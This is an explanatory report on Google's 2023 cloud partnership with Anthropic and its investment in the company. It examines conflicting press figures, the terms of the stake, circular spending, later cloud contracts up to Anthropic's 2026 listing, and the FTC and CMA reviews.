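# Anthropic's February 2023 cloud deal with Google and Google's first stake in the company

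## What was announced in February 2023, and by whom

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. On 3 February 2023, Google Cloud, Google's cloud computing division, announced that Anthropic had chosen it as its preferred cloud provider. Anthropic published its own announcement. Neither announcement mentioned an investment. The Financial Times reported the same day that Google had bought roughly 10% of Anthropic in late 2022 for about $300 million. Much of the coverage treated the cloud partnership and the share purchase as one deal, so the first accounts contradict each other on several points.

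### Anthropic at the start of 2023

Former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had been its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The founders had disagreed with OpenAI's direction, particularly its more commercial focus after a first deal with Microsoft in 2019, according to The Verge's *Google invested $300 million in AI firm founded by former OpenAI researchers*. Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company", and its early research aimed to make language models easier to steer and understand.

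Anthropic had one product, an AI assistant named Claude, which few people could use yet. Google Cloud (2023) wrote in its press release that Anthropic had begun deploying its technology publicly that year, which was a generous description. Bloomberg's *Google Invests Almost $400 Million in ChatGPT Rival Anthropic* (2023) describes the same step as a limited test, begun in January, of a chatbot not yet open to the public.

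Anthropic had raised money in two rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first, which raised $124 million in May 2021 for what Anthropic (2021) called "computationally-intensive research". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic planned to put that money into "large-scale experimental infrastructure". It had a team of 40 at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022).

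Most of the second round came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund. Alameda had put in $500 million and was Anthropic's biggest investor, according to a Financial Times passage that a reader copied into the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Google invests USD300mn in artificial intelligence start-up*. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the estate soon listed the Anthropic holding among the assets that might help repay creditors.

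Google's relationship with Anthropic began before FTX collapsed in November 2022, so it did not start as a replacement for FTX's money. The UK Competition and Markets Authority later examined the partnership, and its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) dates the first version of a side letter between the two companies to October 2022. (A side letter is a separate agreement that gives one investor rights beyond those attached to its shares.) FTX's bankruptcy did, however, remove Anthropic's largest backer as a source of further funds.

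### Why a model developer rents computing

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Both take an enormous number of calculations, so developers use chips that can do many at once. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, and Nvidia now dominates the GPU market. Google designed an alternative for AI work, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

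*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), notes that Nvidia sold its GPUs to anyone who could pay for them, while Google did not sell its TPUs when the report was written. A developer that wanted to use TPUs therefore had to become a customer of Google's cloud.

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing from its own data centres. The FTC staff studied Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure. Customers get machines on demand, whereas setting up their own can take months. For AI work, the chips are only part of what customers rent. The chips must constantly pass results to one another while a model trains, which requires specialised networks, and they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.

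A young company could hardly have built all this itself, judging by later figures. Amodei said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, more than the $704 million Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024 alone, most of it on servers and data centres. Servers were also difficult to rent. By April 2023, two months after the Google announcement, some AI developers were reportedly waiting months for suitable ones. One of the cloud companies told the FTC that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" a developer could use. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want a large supplier, whether or not it wanted that supplier as a shareholder.

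### What the two companies announced

The two announcements describe the partnership differently. Google Cloud called itself Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", which allows for other providers, while Anthropic wrote that it had selected Google Cloud as "its cloud provider". But Google also wrote that Claude "runs on Google Cloud as will other systems developed by Anthropic", so a reader could take either announcement to mean that all of Anthropic's work would go to Google.

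At least one trade article, Data Center Dynamics' *Google invested $300m in AI firm Anthropic, gains it as cloud customer*, reported that Google received "an exclusive cloud contract" in return for its investment. Neither company had used the word "exclusive", and the CMA, which saw the agreements in 2024, described the supply of computing as non-exclusive.

The two announcements also differed on who would do what. Google's release says that Google "intends to build" large clusters of TPUs and GPUs (chips wired together so that they can share one job), and that Anthropic "plans to use" them to train and deploy its systems. These are statements of intention, and the release gives no price, quantity or end date. Anthropic described a more active role for itself, saying the partnership would let the companies "co-develop AI computing systems". Google's release has no equivalent statement, and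 neither company explained what joint development would involve. It may have meant little more than engineers from both companies working out how to run Anthropic's models on Google's machines.

Google Cloud wrote that Anthropic had chosen it for its expertise in large machine-learning systems and "as a partner with shared values around safe and beneficial development of AI". James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, said that Google thought it imperative to pursue AI "boldly and responsibly" and that the partnership fitted this philosophy. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, presented Anthropic as an example of the AI start-ups that Google's open infrastructure could serve.

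Amodei's own statements are about infrastructure. In Google's release, he praised the cloud as "open and flexible" and looked forward to scaling up Anthropic's systems in the coming months. In its own announcement, Anthropic explained the deal by saying that it was about to offer its systems to "a larger set of people" and needed performance and scale. It mentioned safety only when describing the "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems it wanted to build on Google's machines. The claim that shared values helped decide the matter thus comes from Google, the seller, in its press release. It may be true, but Anthropic would have needed the computing in any case.

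### The Financial Times report and who confirmed it

The Financial Times reported that Google's cloud division had made the investment, and that bringing Anthropic's data-intensive work into Google's data centres was part of an effort to catch up with Microsoft. The division was also working with AI start-ups including Cohere and C3. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the arrangement for its terms. It first reported that Anthropic was required to spend the money on Google's computing, but other outlets contradicted this within a day.

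Accounts differ on whether Google confirmed the investment. Bloomberg, which had its own unnamed source and credited the Financial Times with the first report, said both companies declined to comment on it. Four days later, ETCentric's *Google’s Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023) quoted a Financial Times sentence in which Google confirmed that it had invested and that Anthropic was a large customer of its cloud, but declined to say more.

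Other outlets reported this as more definite. MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment* says Google confirmed the $300 million figure to the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Google invests $300M in generative AI startup Anthropic as competition looms* (2023) says Google itself "revealed" the sum. International Business Times reported that Kurian had confirmed an investment over the weekend without giving the amount, but the tweet it quoted as evidence mentions only start-ups using Google's infrastructure.

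The sentence that ETCentric quotes is probably the best guide, since it is the closest to the original reporting and the stronger versions could easily have been based on it. If so, Google acknowledged in early February 2023 that it had invested, but did not disclose the amount, the size of the stake or the terms. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this if Google answered one newspaper and not the other, or answered later in the day.

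Anthropic seems to have confirmed nothing about the investment at the time. In June 2023 its law firm, Orrick, publicly acknowledged that Google was a shareholder by naming it among the investors in a later $450 million round (*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research*, 2023). By July 2024, when the CMA was looking into the partnership, Anthropic itself was referring to "Google's investment", in a statement printed in ABC News' *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*. Neither statement gives the date or price of the first purchase. The side letter of October 2022 supports the Financial Times on timing, because it shows that the two companies were agreeing on investor rights late that year.

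Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI gave reporters an obvious model for linking the stake to the cloud contract. OpenAI's ChatGPT had become hugely popular within weeks of its release in November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft committed a further $10 billion to the company. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, put Microsoft's earlier investments at $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. OpenAI got money and the use of Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's technology into its products, including the Bing search engine.

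The arrangement only partly resembled Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft relied much more heavily on its partner's models at the time. The Financial Times reported that Google's role at Anthropic was limited to supplying technology, and The Verge saw no clear sign that Google planned to put Claude into its own services. Google had its own language models, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on 2 February that the company would release chatbots within "weeks and months". Google was therefore about to compete with a start-up that it supplied with computing and partly owned.

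### Timeline, October 2022 to February 2023

- **October 2022:** Google and Anthropic sign the first version of their side letter. The public learns of the date only in December 2024, when the CMA publishes its decision.
- **November 2022:** FTX and Alameda Research file for bankruptcy. Later in the month OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **Late 2022:** Google buys its stake, according to the Financial Times.
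- **January 2023:** Anthropic begins a limited test of Claude. Microsoft announces its new investment in OpenAI.
- **31 January 2023:** Farrell (2023), in *AI Startup Anthropic Close to Securing $5 Billion Valuation*, reports that Anthropic is about to raise $300 million, and does not mention a purchase already made.
- **3 February 2023:** Google Cloud and Anthropic announce their partnership. The Financial Times reports the stake, and Bloomberg follows with a figure of almost $400 million.
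- **4 February 2023:** The Verge corrects its article to state that the investment and the cloud agreement are separate deals.

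## Google's stake: the money, the share and the rights attached

### The price and the percentage

The Financial Times's figures, $300 million for 10% of Anthropic, imply that the whole company was worth $3 billion. Other reports that week put the valuation near $5 billion, at which $300 million would buy only 6%. Mollman, writing in Fortune the day after the announcement, gave the $300 million, the 10% and the $5 billion valuation as parts of one deal.

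The $5 billion figure came from a different deal. On 29 January, five days before Google's purchase became public, *ChatGPT rivals Anthropic AI and Character AI reportedly chasing megabuck funding rounds* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic was close to raising $300 million at a valuation of roughly $5 billion. Anthropic was still negotiating that round, whereas Google had reportedly bought its shares in late 2022. The valuation seems to have fallen by March, when *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* (Clark, 2023) reported that the venture capital firm Spark Capital was leading the round, which valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new investment.

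Reporters also disagreed about how much Google had paid. Bloomberg's source said almost $400 million, and one of Clark's two sources said $400 million. According to a PYMNTS summary, Clark also reported that Anthropic had already raised $1.1 billion. The first two rounds brought in $704 million, so adding $400 million from Google gives almost exactly that total, while adding $300 million falls about $100 million short.

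The percentage of Anthropic that each sum would buy depends on the valuation:

| Sum paid | At $3 billion | At $4.1 billion | At $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 10% | 7.3% | 6% |
| $400 million | 13.3% | 9.8% | 8% |

Spark's valuation of $4.1 billion is the best guide to what Google's shares were worth, because it comes from a share sale only a few months later and includes Google's holding. At that valuation, a $400 million holding is 9.8% of the company, which fits the Financial Times's "about 10 per cent".

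Share prices support the same conclusion. *Anthropic Report* (2024), which the data vendor Notice.co compiled from corporate filings, lists 87.4 million authorised shares for Anthropic's second round (Series B) at $11.2261 each, worth $981.5 million in total. Anthropic had announced only $580 million for that round in April 2022, which is $401.5 million less, so Google probably bought extra Series B shares at the April price. Notice.co does not say who bought which shares, and its total assumes that Anthropic sold every share it authorised.

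Notice.co lists the Spark round (Series C) at $11.2261, the same as the April price, which suggests that the share price did not move between April 2022 and March 2023. If Google paid that price too, it did not get a lower one in late 2022, before ChatGPT pushed up the value of AI companies. A lower price would have been the simplest way to reconcile the $300 million with the 10% stake. There is also no sign that the 10% included convertible notes, since reports of Google's notes begin only in October 2023.

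Google probably paid about $400 million for its 10%, and the $300 million figure was probably wrong. Someone may have confused Google's investment with the $300 million that Anthropic was raising from other investors at the time. This is an inference, however, and the Financial Times had three sources for its terms.

### The $550 million reported later

In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal gave another figure. In a passage quoted in the FTC staff report, it said Google had "already invested $550 million in Anthropic earlier this year". The newspaper did not explain how this related to the purchase in late 2022.

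The $550 million probably includes that purchase. Anthropic named Google among the investors when it announced its $450 million Series C in May 2023. Notice.co divides that round into two classes of shares, one worth about $296 million and the other almost exactly $150 million. If Google bought the second class, that purchase and its earlier $400 million add up to $550 million. If the first purchase was only $300 million, Google would have had to invest $250 million in the Series C, more than half of a round that another investor led.

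"Earlier this year" was probably loose wording for investments that began in late 2022 and totaled $550 million, perhaps because the public first heard of the investment in February 2023. If Google had invested $550 million in 2023 on top of its first purchase, it would have spent between $850 million and $950 million by the autumn. That is more than the total for all the shares Notice.co lists after the original $580 million, which come to about $848 million even with Spark's included.

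### Shares without votes

The CMA's November 2024 decision gives the fullest official account of what Google received for its money, although the public version omits the sums and percentages at the companies' request. It describes a series of purchases of non-voting shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but no vote on its decisions, and a series of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms.

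A convertible note lets a company take an investor's money before the two agree on what the shares are worth. This was useful to Anthropic in October 2023. It had discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, which some investors thought was too high, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023). Google's notes could convert only into non-voting shares, so lending Anthropic more money would not give Google a vote.

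Google had no right to appoint a director. According to court filings that Anthropic submitted in a US antitrust case against Google, Google also had no board observer (someone who attends board meetings without voting). The New York Times published these details in *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) after Anthropic's law firm sent it an unredacted copy of the filings.

The terms of the non-voting shares, by then called Class N, became clearer when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. They have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. They generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google can sell a buyer votes that it cannot use itself. Most Class N holders, including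 Amazon, are what Anthropic calls strategic business partners.

### The side letter

Google's other rights come from the side letter of October 2022, which the companies last revised in August 2024. It gives Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The public version of the CMA's decision redacts two further rights and examples of those issues.

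Consultation rights let an investor give advice, but the company does not have to follow it. Other investors in Anthropic held the same or similar rights, which was one reason the CMA doubted that Google could use them to steer the company. FTC staff studied Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI, and found that at least one of the three gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They did not say which, so it is unclear whether Google had this right.

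Most of this describes the relationship as it stood in 2024, and much less is certain about the original terms:

- **In place by late 2022:** The side letter existed in its first version. The first shares were probably non-voting, since the CMA describes the whole series of purchases that way.
- **Possibly added later:** The CMA does not say which version of the side letter introduced the consultation rights. They may date from October 2022 or from one of the revisions.
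- **Almost certainly added later:** The known convertible notes date from October 2023 onwards. An agreement to sell Claude through Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers, dates from March 2024.

The court filings also revealed that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic. This limit too may have been added later. Directly after describing Google's share purchases, the CMA says the companies "have since agreed" something, but redacts the rest of the sentence. The missing words could describe the 15% limit, but they could just as well concern something else.

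### How the stake grew

In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more through a convertible note. It paid $500 million immediately and promised the other $1.5 billion for later. Amazon had just agreed to invest up to $4 billion, also through notes, and Bloomberg's sources said Google had been reluctant to commit that much. Google had also signed a multi-year cloud contract with Anthropic that was reportedly larger than the new investment.

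The Information later reported a further investment of more than $1 billion. By March 2025 Google had invested over $3 billion in total and owned 14% of Anthropic, according to The New York Times. Google was due to lend Anthropic another $750 million that September under a note agreed in 2023. This loan was probably part of the outstanding $1.5 billion. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, so 14% would have been worth about $8.6 billion.

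The sums became much larger in April 2026, when Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the first $10 billion bought shares at a valuation of $350 billion. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus show Google could tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets.

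Google had invested about $23 billion by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, writes that $20 billion of Google's commitment was still available just before the offering. This implies that Google had already paid $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion. Adding the first $10 billion from April and the roughly $3 billion from earlier years gives about $23 billion, so Lichtenberg's figure is consistent with the earlier reports.

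Google then bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale held alongside the public offering. This reduced the amount Anthropic could still request under the April agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic's final prospectus gives Google's resulting stake as 13.4%, or about 1.77 billion Class N shares. They were worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83, and Google had paid roughly $33 billion in all. The percentage would fall slightly if the banks running the offering bought the extra shares available to them.

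### Why Google had to keep buying

Google reportedly owned about 10% of Anthropic after spending $300 million to $400 million, and 13.4% after spending about $33 billion. Its percentage rose so little because Anthropic kept issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage held by anyone who does not buy any. For example, an investor with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%. If the company sells 25 new shares to others, the investor owns 10 of 125, or 8%. To stay at 10%, the investor must buy a tenth of the new shares.

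Buying a tenth of Anthropic's $450 million Series C cost $45 million. The public offering and private sale together raised about $105 billion for Anthropic before the banks' extra shares, so an investor would have needed to spend about $14 billion to maintain a 13.4% stake. Google spent $10 billion, so its percentage probably fell slightly. Without that purchase, its stake would have been about 12.5%.

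The price of 1% of Anthropic also rose, from about $41 million at Spark's valuation in March 2023 to about $3.5 billion at the valuation Google accepted in April 2026. At the offer price, 1% of the shares outstanding cost about $11 billion. Google's first purchase made up less than 2% of the $23 billion it had invested before the offering, but bought a stake of roughly 10% at the time.

How steady Google's stake appears depends on how one counts the shares. The 13.4% is a share of the stock that existed after the offering. Investors often use a "fully diluted" count instead, which adds shares the company may have to issue later, for instance to employees or holders of convertible notes. Amazon alone held notes that could turn into about 1.5 billion more shares. Fortune valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, well above the roughly $1.1 trillion value of the existing shares,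 so its figure probably includes such future shares. Google's $147 billion is just under 10% of that larger total. The CMA used the fully diluted measure in 2024, but the press reports of 10% and 14% do not specify a measure, so the percentages from different years are only roughly comparable.

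## The computing terms, and whether the investment paid for them

In February 2023 Google announced plans for chip clusters on which Anthropic would train and run Claude, but gave no price, quantity or end date. Neither company said whether Anthropic would get a discount or have to spend a minimum amount. Google Cloud said Anthropic would continue its research on the same infrastructure as Google Search and YouTube.

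Google told the CMA in 2024 how much Anthropic had committed to spend and over what period, but the CMA redacted both. The CMA did disclose that Google supplied the computing under several agreements, and that the capacity included Nvidia chips as well as TPUs. The sums reporters have published since come from later contracts, so the public still does not know what Anthropic agreed to spend in February 2023.

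### Why "preferred" did not mean exclusive

Neither company said what "preferred" meant. Anthropic could have promised to give Google most of its computing work, or the word could have been little more than publicity.

Data Center Dynamics called the contract exclusive and said Google Cloud would now handle the vast computing Anthropic was likely to need. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI probably encouraged this reading. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and it repeated the word "exclusive" in an announcement on 23 January 2023, which the FTC staff report quotes. Google would hardly have used a weaker word in its own announcement eleven days later if its contract had been exclusive.

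The CMA's description of the supply as non-exclusive also suggests that Anthropic could use other cloud providers, although it concerns the agreements as they stood in 2024. Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence for 2023. That September, seven months after the Google announcement, it named Amazon its primary cloud provider, so either the original contract allowed this or Google agreed to change it. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* also reports that the large Google contract did not require Anthropic to use only Google's cloud.

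### Whether Anthropic had to spend the money at Google

The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic had to spend Google's investment on computing from Google. If so, Google was buying shares with money it would get back as sales.

The Verge repeated the claim more loosely, writing that Anthropic "is required to buy" cloud computing from Google. On the morning of 4 February it corrected the article, calling the requirement incorrect and describing the cloud agreement as "a separate deal to the $300 million investment". It did not name a source for the correction. Fortune (2023) still presented the investment and the computing as one package that day.

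The Financial Times also seems to have softened its own account. By 7 February ETCentric was quoting a version in which the investment helped Anthropic's finances "at a time when it is buying substantial computing resources" from Google. This wording says only that the investment and the purchases happened at the same time. The newspaper still suggested a connection, however, as MediaPost reported that it compared the deal to Microsoft's earlier "cash-for-computing investment" in OpenAI.

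The Verge's correction, if it is right, rules out a clause that forced Anthropic to use Google's cloud, but it does not show that the investment and the cloud contract were independent. Google might have bought the shares only because it expected the cloud contract to follow, or each contract might have depended on the other. Google's cloud division reportedly made the investment, and the people running it almost certainly considered the sales it might bring.

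Even a strict requirement to spend the $300 million at Google might have changed little. Google Cloud (2023) wrote that November that the two companies had worked closely since Anthropic's founding in 2021, and that Anthropic had built one of the industry's largest clusters on Google's software for managing many machines at once. Anthropic was probably a substantial customer before Google became a shareholder. If it was going to spend that much at Google anyway, using the investment to do so would have freed the same amount of its other money for salaries or other suppliers. The requirement would have mattered only if Anthropic wanted to take much of that work elsewhere.

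Most likely, the companies signed separate contracts and Google bought the shares partly to win or keep a large cloud customer. The stricter claim may have been true of the original terms, but no published document confirms it.

### What the FTC found in internal documents

The FTC staff had evidence that the reporters lacked. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies in its study to hand over information about their partnerships, and it collected their answers until September.

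At least one of the three cloud companies (Google, Amazon and Microsoft) had said publicly that its investments were separate from its customers' spending commitments, and that one team decided to invest while another negotiated the cloud contract. The FTC staff took this statement from a November 2023 Wall Street Journal article. The summary in RightsTech's *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups* (2023) covers all three companies and does not show which of them made the statement.

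The internal documents, however, suggested to the staff that several of the five companies "may view investments as linked" to cloud commitments. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

The FTC staff hid the companies' identities, so this could refer to Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The documents also cover all three partnerships up to 2024, and most of what the staff saw may concern the larger deals of 2023. The documents make it more plausible that Google linked the stake to the cloud contract in 2022, but they do not prove it.

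The staff also compared the sums that had become public by January 2025. Google had invested or promised $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, so Google's money could have covered at most 85% of that commitment. Amazon had invested or promised $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. That commitment figure left out anything Anthropic had agreed to spend in return for Amazon's latest $4 billion investment.

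Anthropic signed the $3 billion contract before it received Google's new financing of October 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Music Business Worldwide. A source told BNN Bloomberg (2023) the same. The contract and the financing may still have been linked. Anthropic may have been more willing to commit because it expected the money, and its commitment to buy may have made Google more willing to invest.

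### How circular spending works

The FTC staff call it "circular spending" when a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer spends much of the money on that company's cloud. They wrote that the investor is then, to a significant extent, contributing computing rather than cash.

Suppose Google invests $300 million, the sum first reported, and Anthropic spends all of it on Google Cloud. Suppose also that computing with a list price of $1 costs Google 60 cents to provide, including chips, buildings, power and staff. **The 60 cents is an invented figure, used here only for the arithmetic.**

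1. Google pays Anthropic $300 million and receives shares.
2. Anthropic pays the $300 million back to Google for computing, probably over several years. Google records $300 million in cloud sales.
3. Google spends $180 million providing that computing.

Google has now spent $180 million overall and holds shares for which it nominally paid $300 million. Anthropic has spent all the cash and received computing with a list price of $300 million, so in effect it has paid for that computing with shares.

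Google's apparent 40% discount on the shares is real only if it would not have earned the $120 million margin without investing. If Anthropic would have bought the same computing anyway, Google would have earned that margin and kept its $300 million. The same is true if another customer would have paid full price for the machines. A lower price for Anthropic also reduces the benefit, because $300 million then buys more computing, which costs Google more to provide.

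| What would have happened without the investment | Price Anthropic pays | What the shares really cost Google |
|---|---|---|
| The machines stand idle | List price | $180 million |
| The machines stand idle | One third off | $270 million |
| Anthropic buys the same computing anyway | List price | $300 million |
| Another customer rents the machines | List price | $300 million |

AI servers were scarce in early 2023, so Google could probably have rented many of the machines to someone else. But it was also planning to build new clusters, and a large customer might have persuaded it to build more. The real cost of the shares was probably between the extremes in the table.

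These partnerships included discounts. The FTC staff found that some were much larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised, but the staff could not say how they compared with the discounts other big customers negotiated in private. In this example, a discount above 40% would mean selling at a loss. Google advertised about 56% off some GPU services for customers who committed for three years, so its real costs are presumably well below 60% of its list prices.

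Circular spending also reduces how much the investor can lose. If Anthropic spent the whole $300 million at Google and then failed, the shares would be worthless and Google would lose $180 million. If Anthropic had spent the money on salaries and Amazon's cloud instead, Google would lose all $300 million. A cloud company therefore has good reason to want its investment spent on its own services, even if the contract doesn't require it.

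The cloud provider also has to buy machines before the customer has paid for them. One cloud company in the FTC study thought this carried little risk. If its partner could not raise more money, the company expected at least to recover what it had spent on the equipment. If the partner defaulted, the company thought it could rent the capacity to others or use it internally.

Resale would help Google recover only what it had spent on machines that Anthropic had not yet used. It would not cover losses on the shares or the cost of computing that Anthropic had already consumed. Resale may also recover less when Google needs it most, since a slump that ruined Anthropic could easily reduce other companies' demand for AI chips. If Google had spent $100 million on unused machines and could recover only $60 million by renting them out, it would lose $40 million on top of its other losses.

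### Amazon, and Google's larger contracts

Amazon's September 2023 deal gave Anthropic a second large investor that was also a supplier. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives* reported that Anthropic had committed to train its models on Amazon's chips, although it had announced plans in February to train on Google's.

Anthropic still kept buying from Google. Its contract that autumn was worth more than $3 billion over four years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2023). This averages at least $750 million a year, more than Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds combined. The contract covered TPUs and other cloud services. In November, Google announced that Anthropic was using Google's databases and security software and would run Claude on a new chip, the TPU v5e. Google said this chip could do 2.7 times as much work per dollar as the previous TPU when serving models.

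In April 2025 two sources told Reuters that Anthropic still used TPUs to develop its AI and had not reduced its spending on Google's chips, according to Fidelity's *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Google's role was therefore broader than the November announcement had suggested. That announcement was about inference, which made it look as if Amazon would handle training and Google would handle answering users.

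The contracts then grew quickly. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, *Google, Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions*). In April 2026 Anthropic announced another TPU agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, which it called its "most significant compute commitment to date" (Anthropic, 2026).

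Google's investment of up to $40 billion followed later that month. The expanded deal included 5 gigawatts of computing, measured by the electricity the machines would draw, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had agreed to spend $100 billion to secure up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, which was also making a new investment in Anthropic.

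In May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years. The binding minimum in Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, was lower, at $114.5 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026). An amended filing a week later raised it to about $121.3 billion, and the final prospectus kept that figure. Lichtenberg quotes the condition that Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage". Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) explains that Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

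| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

These minimums don't include further TPU computing that Anthropic plans to buy between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The Information's source may have counted part of this spending, which would explain the higher figure.

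In April 2026 Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider, although its minimum commitment to Google averages 50% more per year than its commitment to Amazon. Actual spending may differ, but "primary" evidently doesn't indicate the size of a contract any more reliably than "preferred" did in 2023.

Google's investments can pay for only a small part of this computing. By the end of the public offering, Google had invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, or 27% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google by July 2033. Most of the rest will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure.

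Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom do contain a restriction like the one the Financial Times first described. Anthropic is leasing equipment from Broadcom for TPU-based computing, at a total rent of about $161.2 billion over five years. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Rijo found in the published contract that Anthropic can never draw this loan as cash and can use it only to pay the rent it owes Broadcom.

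## Concerns about dependence on Google, and how they were tested

### The worries of February 2023

The first headlines about the investment were mostly about competition. Bloomberg called Anthropic a "ChatGPT rival", Fortune called it "an OpenAI challenger", and ETCentric wrote that Google's investment "heats up the AI arms race". Such a race is a safety concern because a company that fears falling behind has less time to test a model before release.

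Anthropic could also be accused of inconsistency. Its founders had objected to OpenAI's commercial turn after its deal with Microsoft, and now they had accepted money and computing power from one of Microsoft's biggest competitors. It was reasonable to ask whether Google would change Anthropic's priorities as the founders thought Microsoft had changed OpenAI's.

Google probably sped up Anthropic's entry into the market but did not cause it, since Anthropic was already testing Claude and negotiating with other investors. Google's computing may have mattered more than its money because AI servers were hard to rent. Computing bills also create commercial pressure, whoever the supplier is, because Anthropic has to earn or raise enough to pay them. That pressure could make a faster release more likely even if Google never asked for one.

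About a year later, others raised more detailed concerns about dependence, mainly competition regulators. The FTC opened its inquiry in January 2024. In February the French competition authority began examining investments in AI developers, including Google's in Anthropic, and the CMA started a formal investigation of the partnership that October. The regulators asked whether Anthropic could leave Google, what Google could learn about Anthropic, and whether Google could steer Anthropic's decisions.

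### The FTC inquiry

The FTC used a legal power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that Lina Khan, its chair, was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments. Later disclosures largely resolved two of these points for Google, which had no board seat and whose supply contract was not exclusive. The link between Google's investment and Anthropic's cloud spending remains disputed.

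The FTC staff published their report in January 2025. They did not assess whether any company had broken the law, and they wrote that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study. Because they hid the companies' identities, a finding about "at least one" cloud company may not be about Google.

Two commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, on the partnerships' possible effects. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He still wrote that the FTC must make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken them as competitors.

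In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak shared Ferguson's objections but wrote that the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

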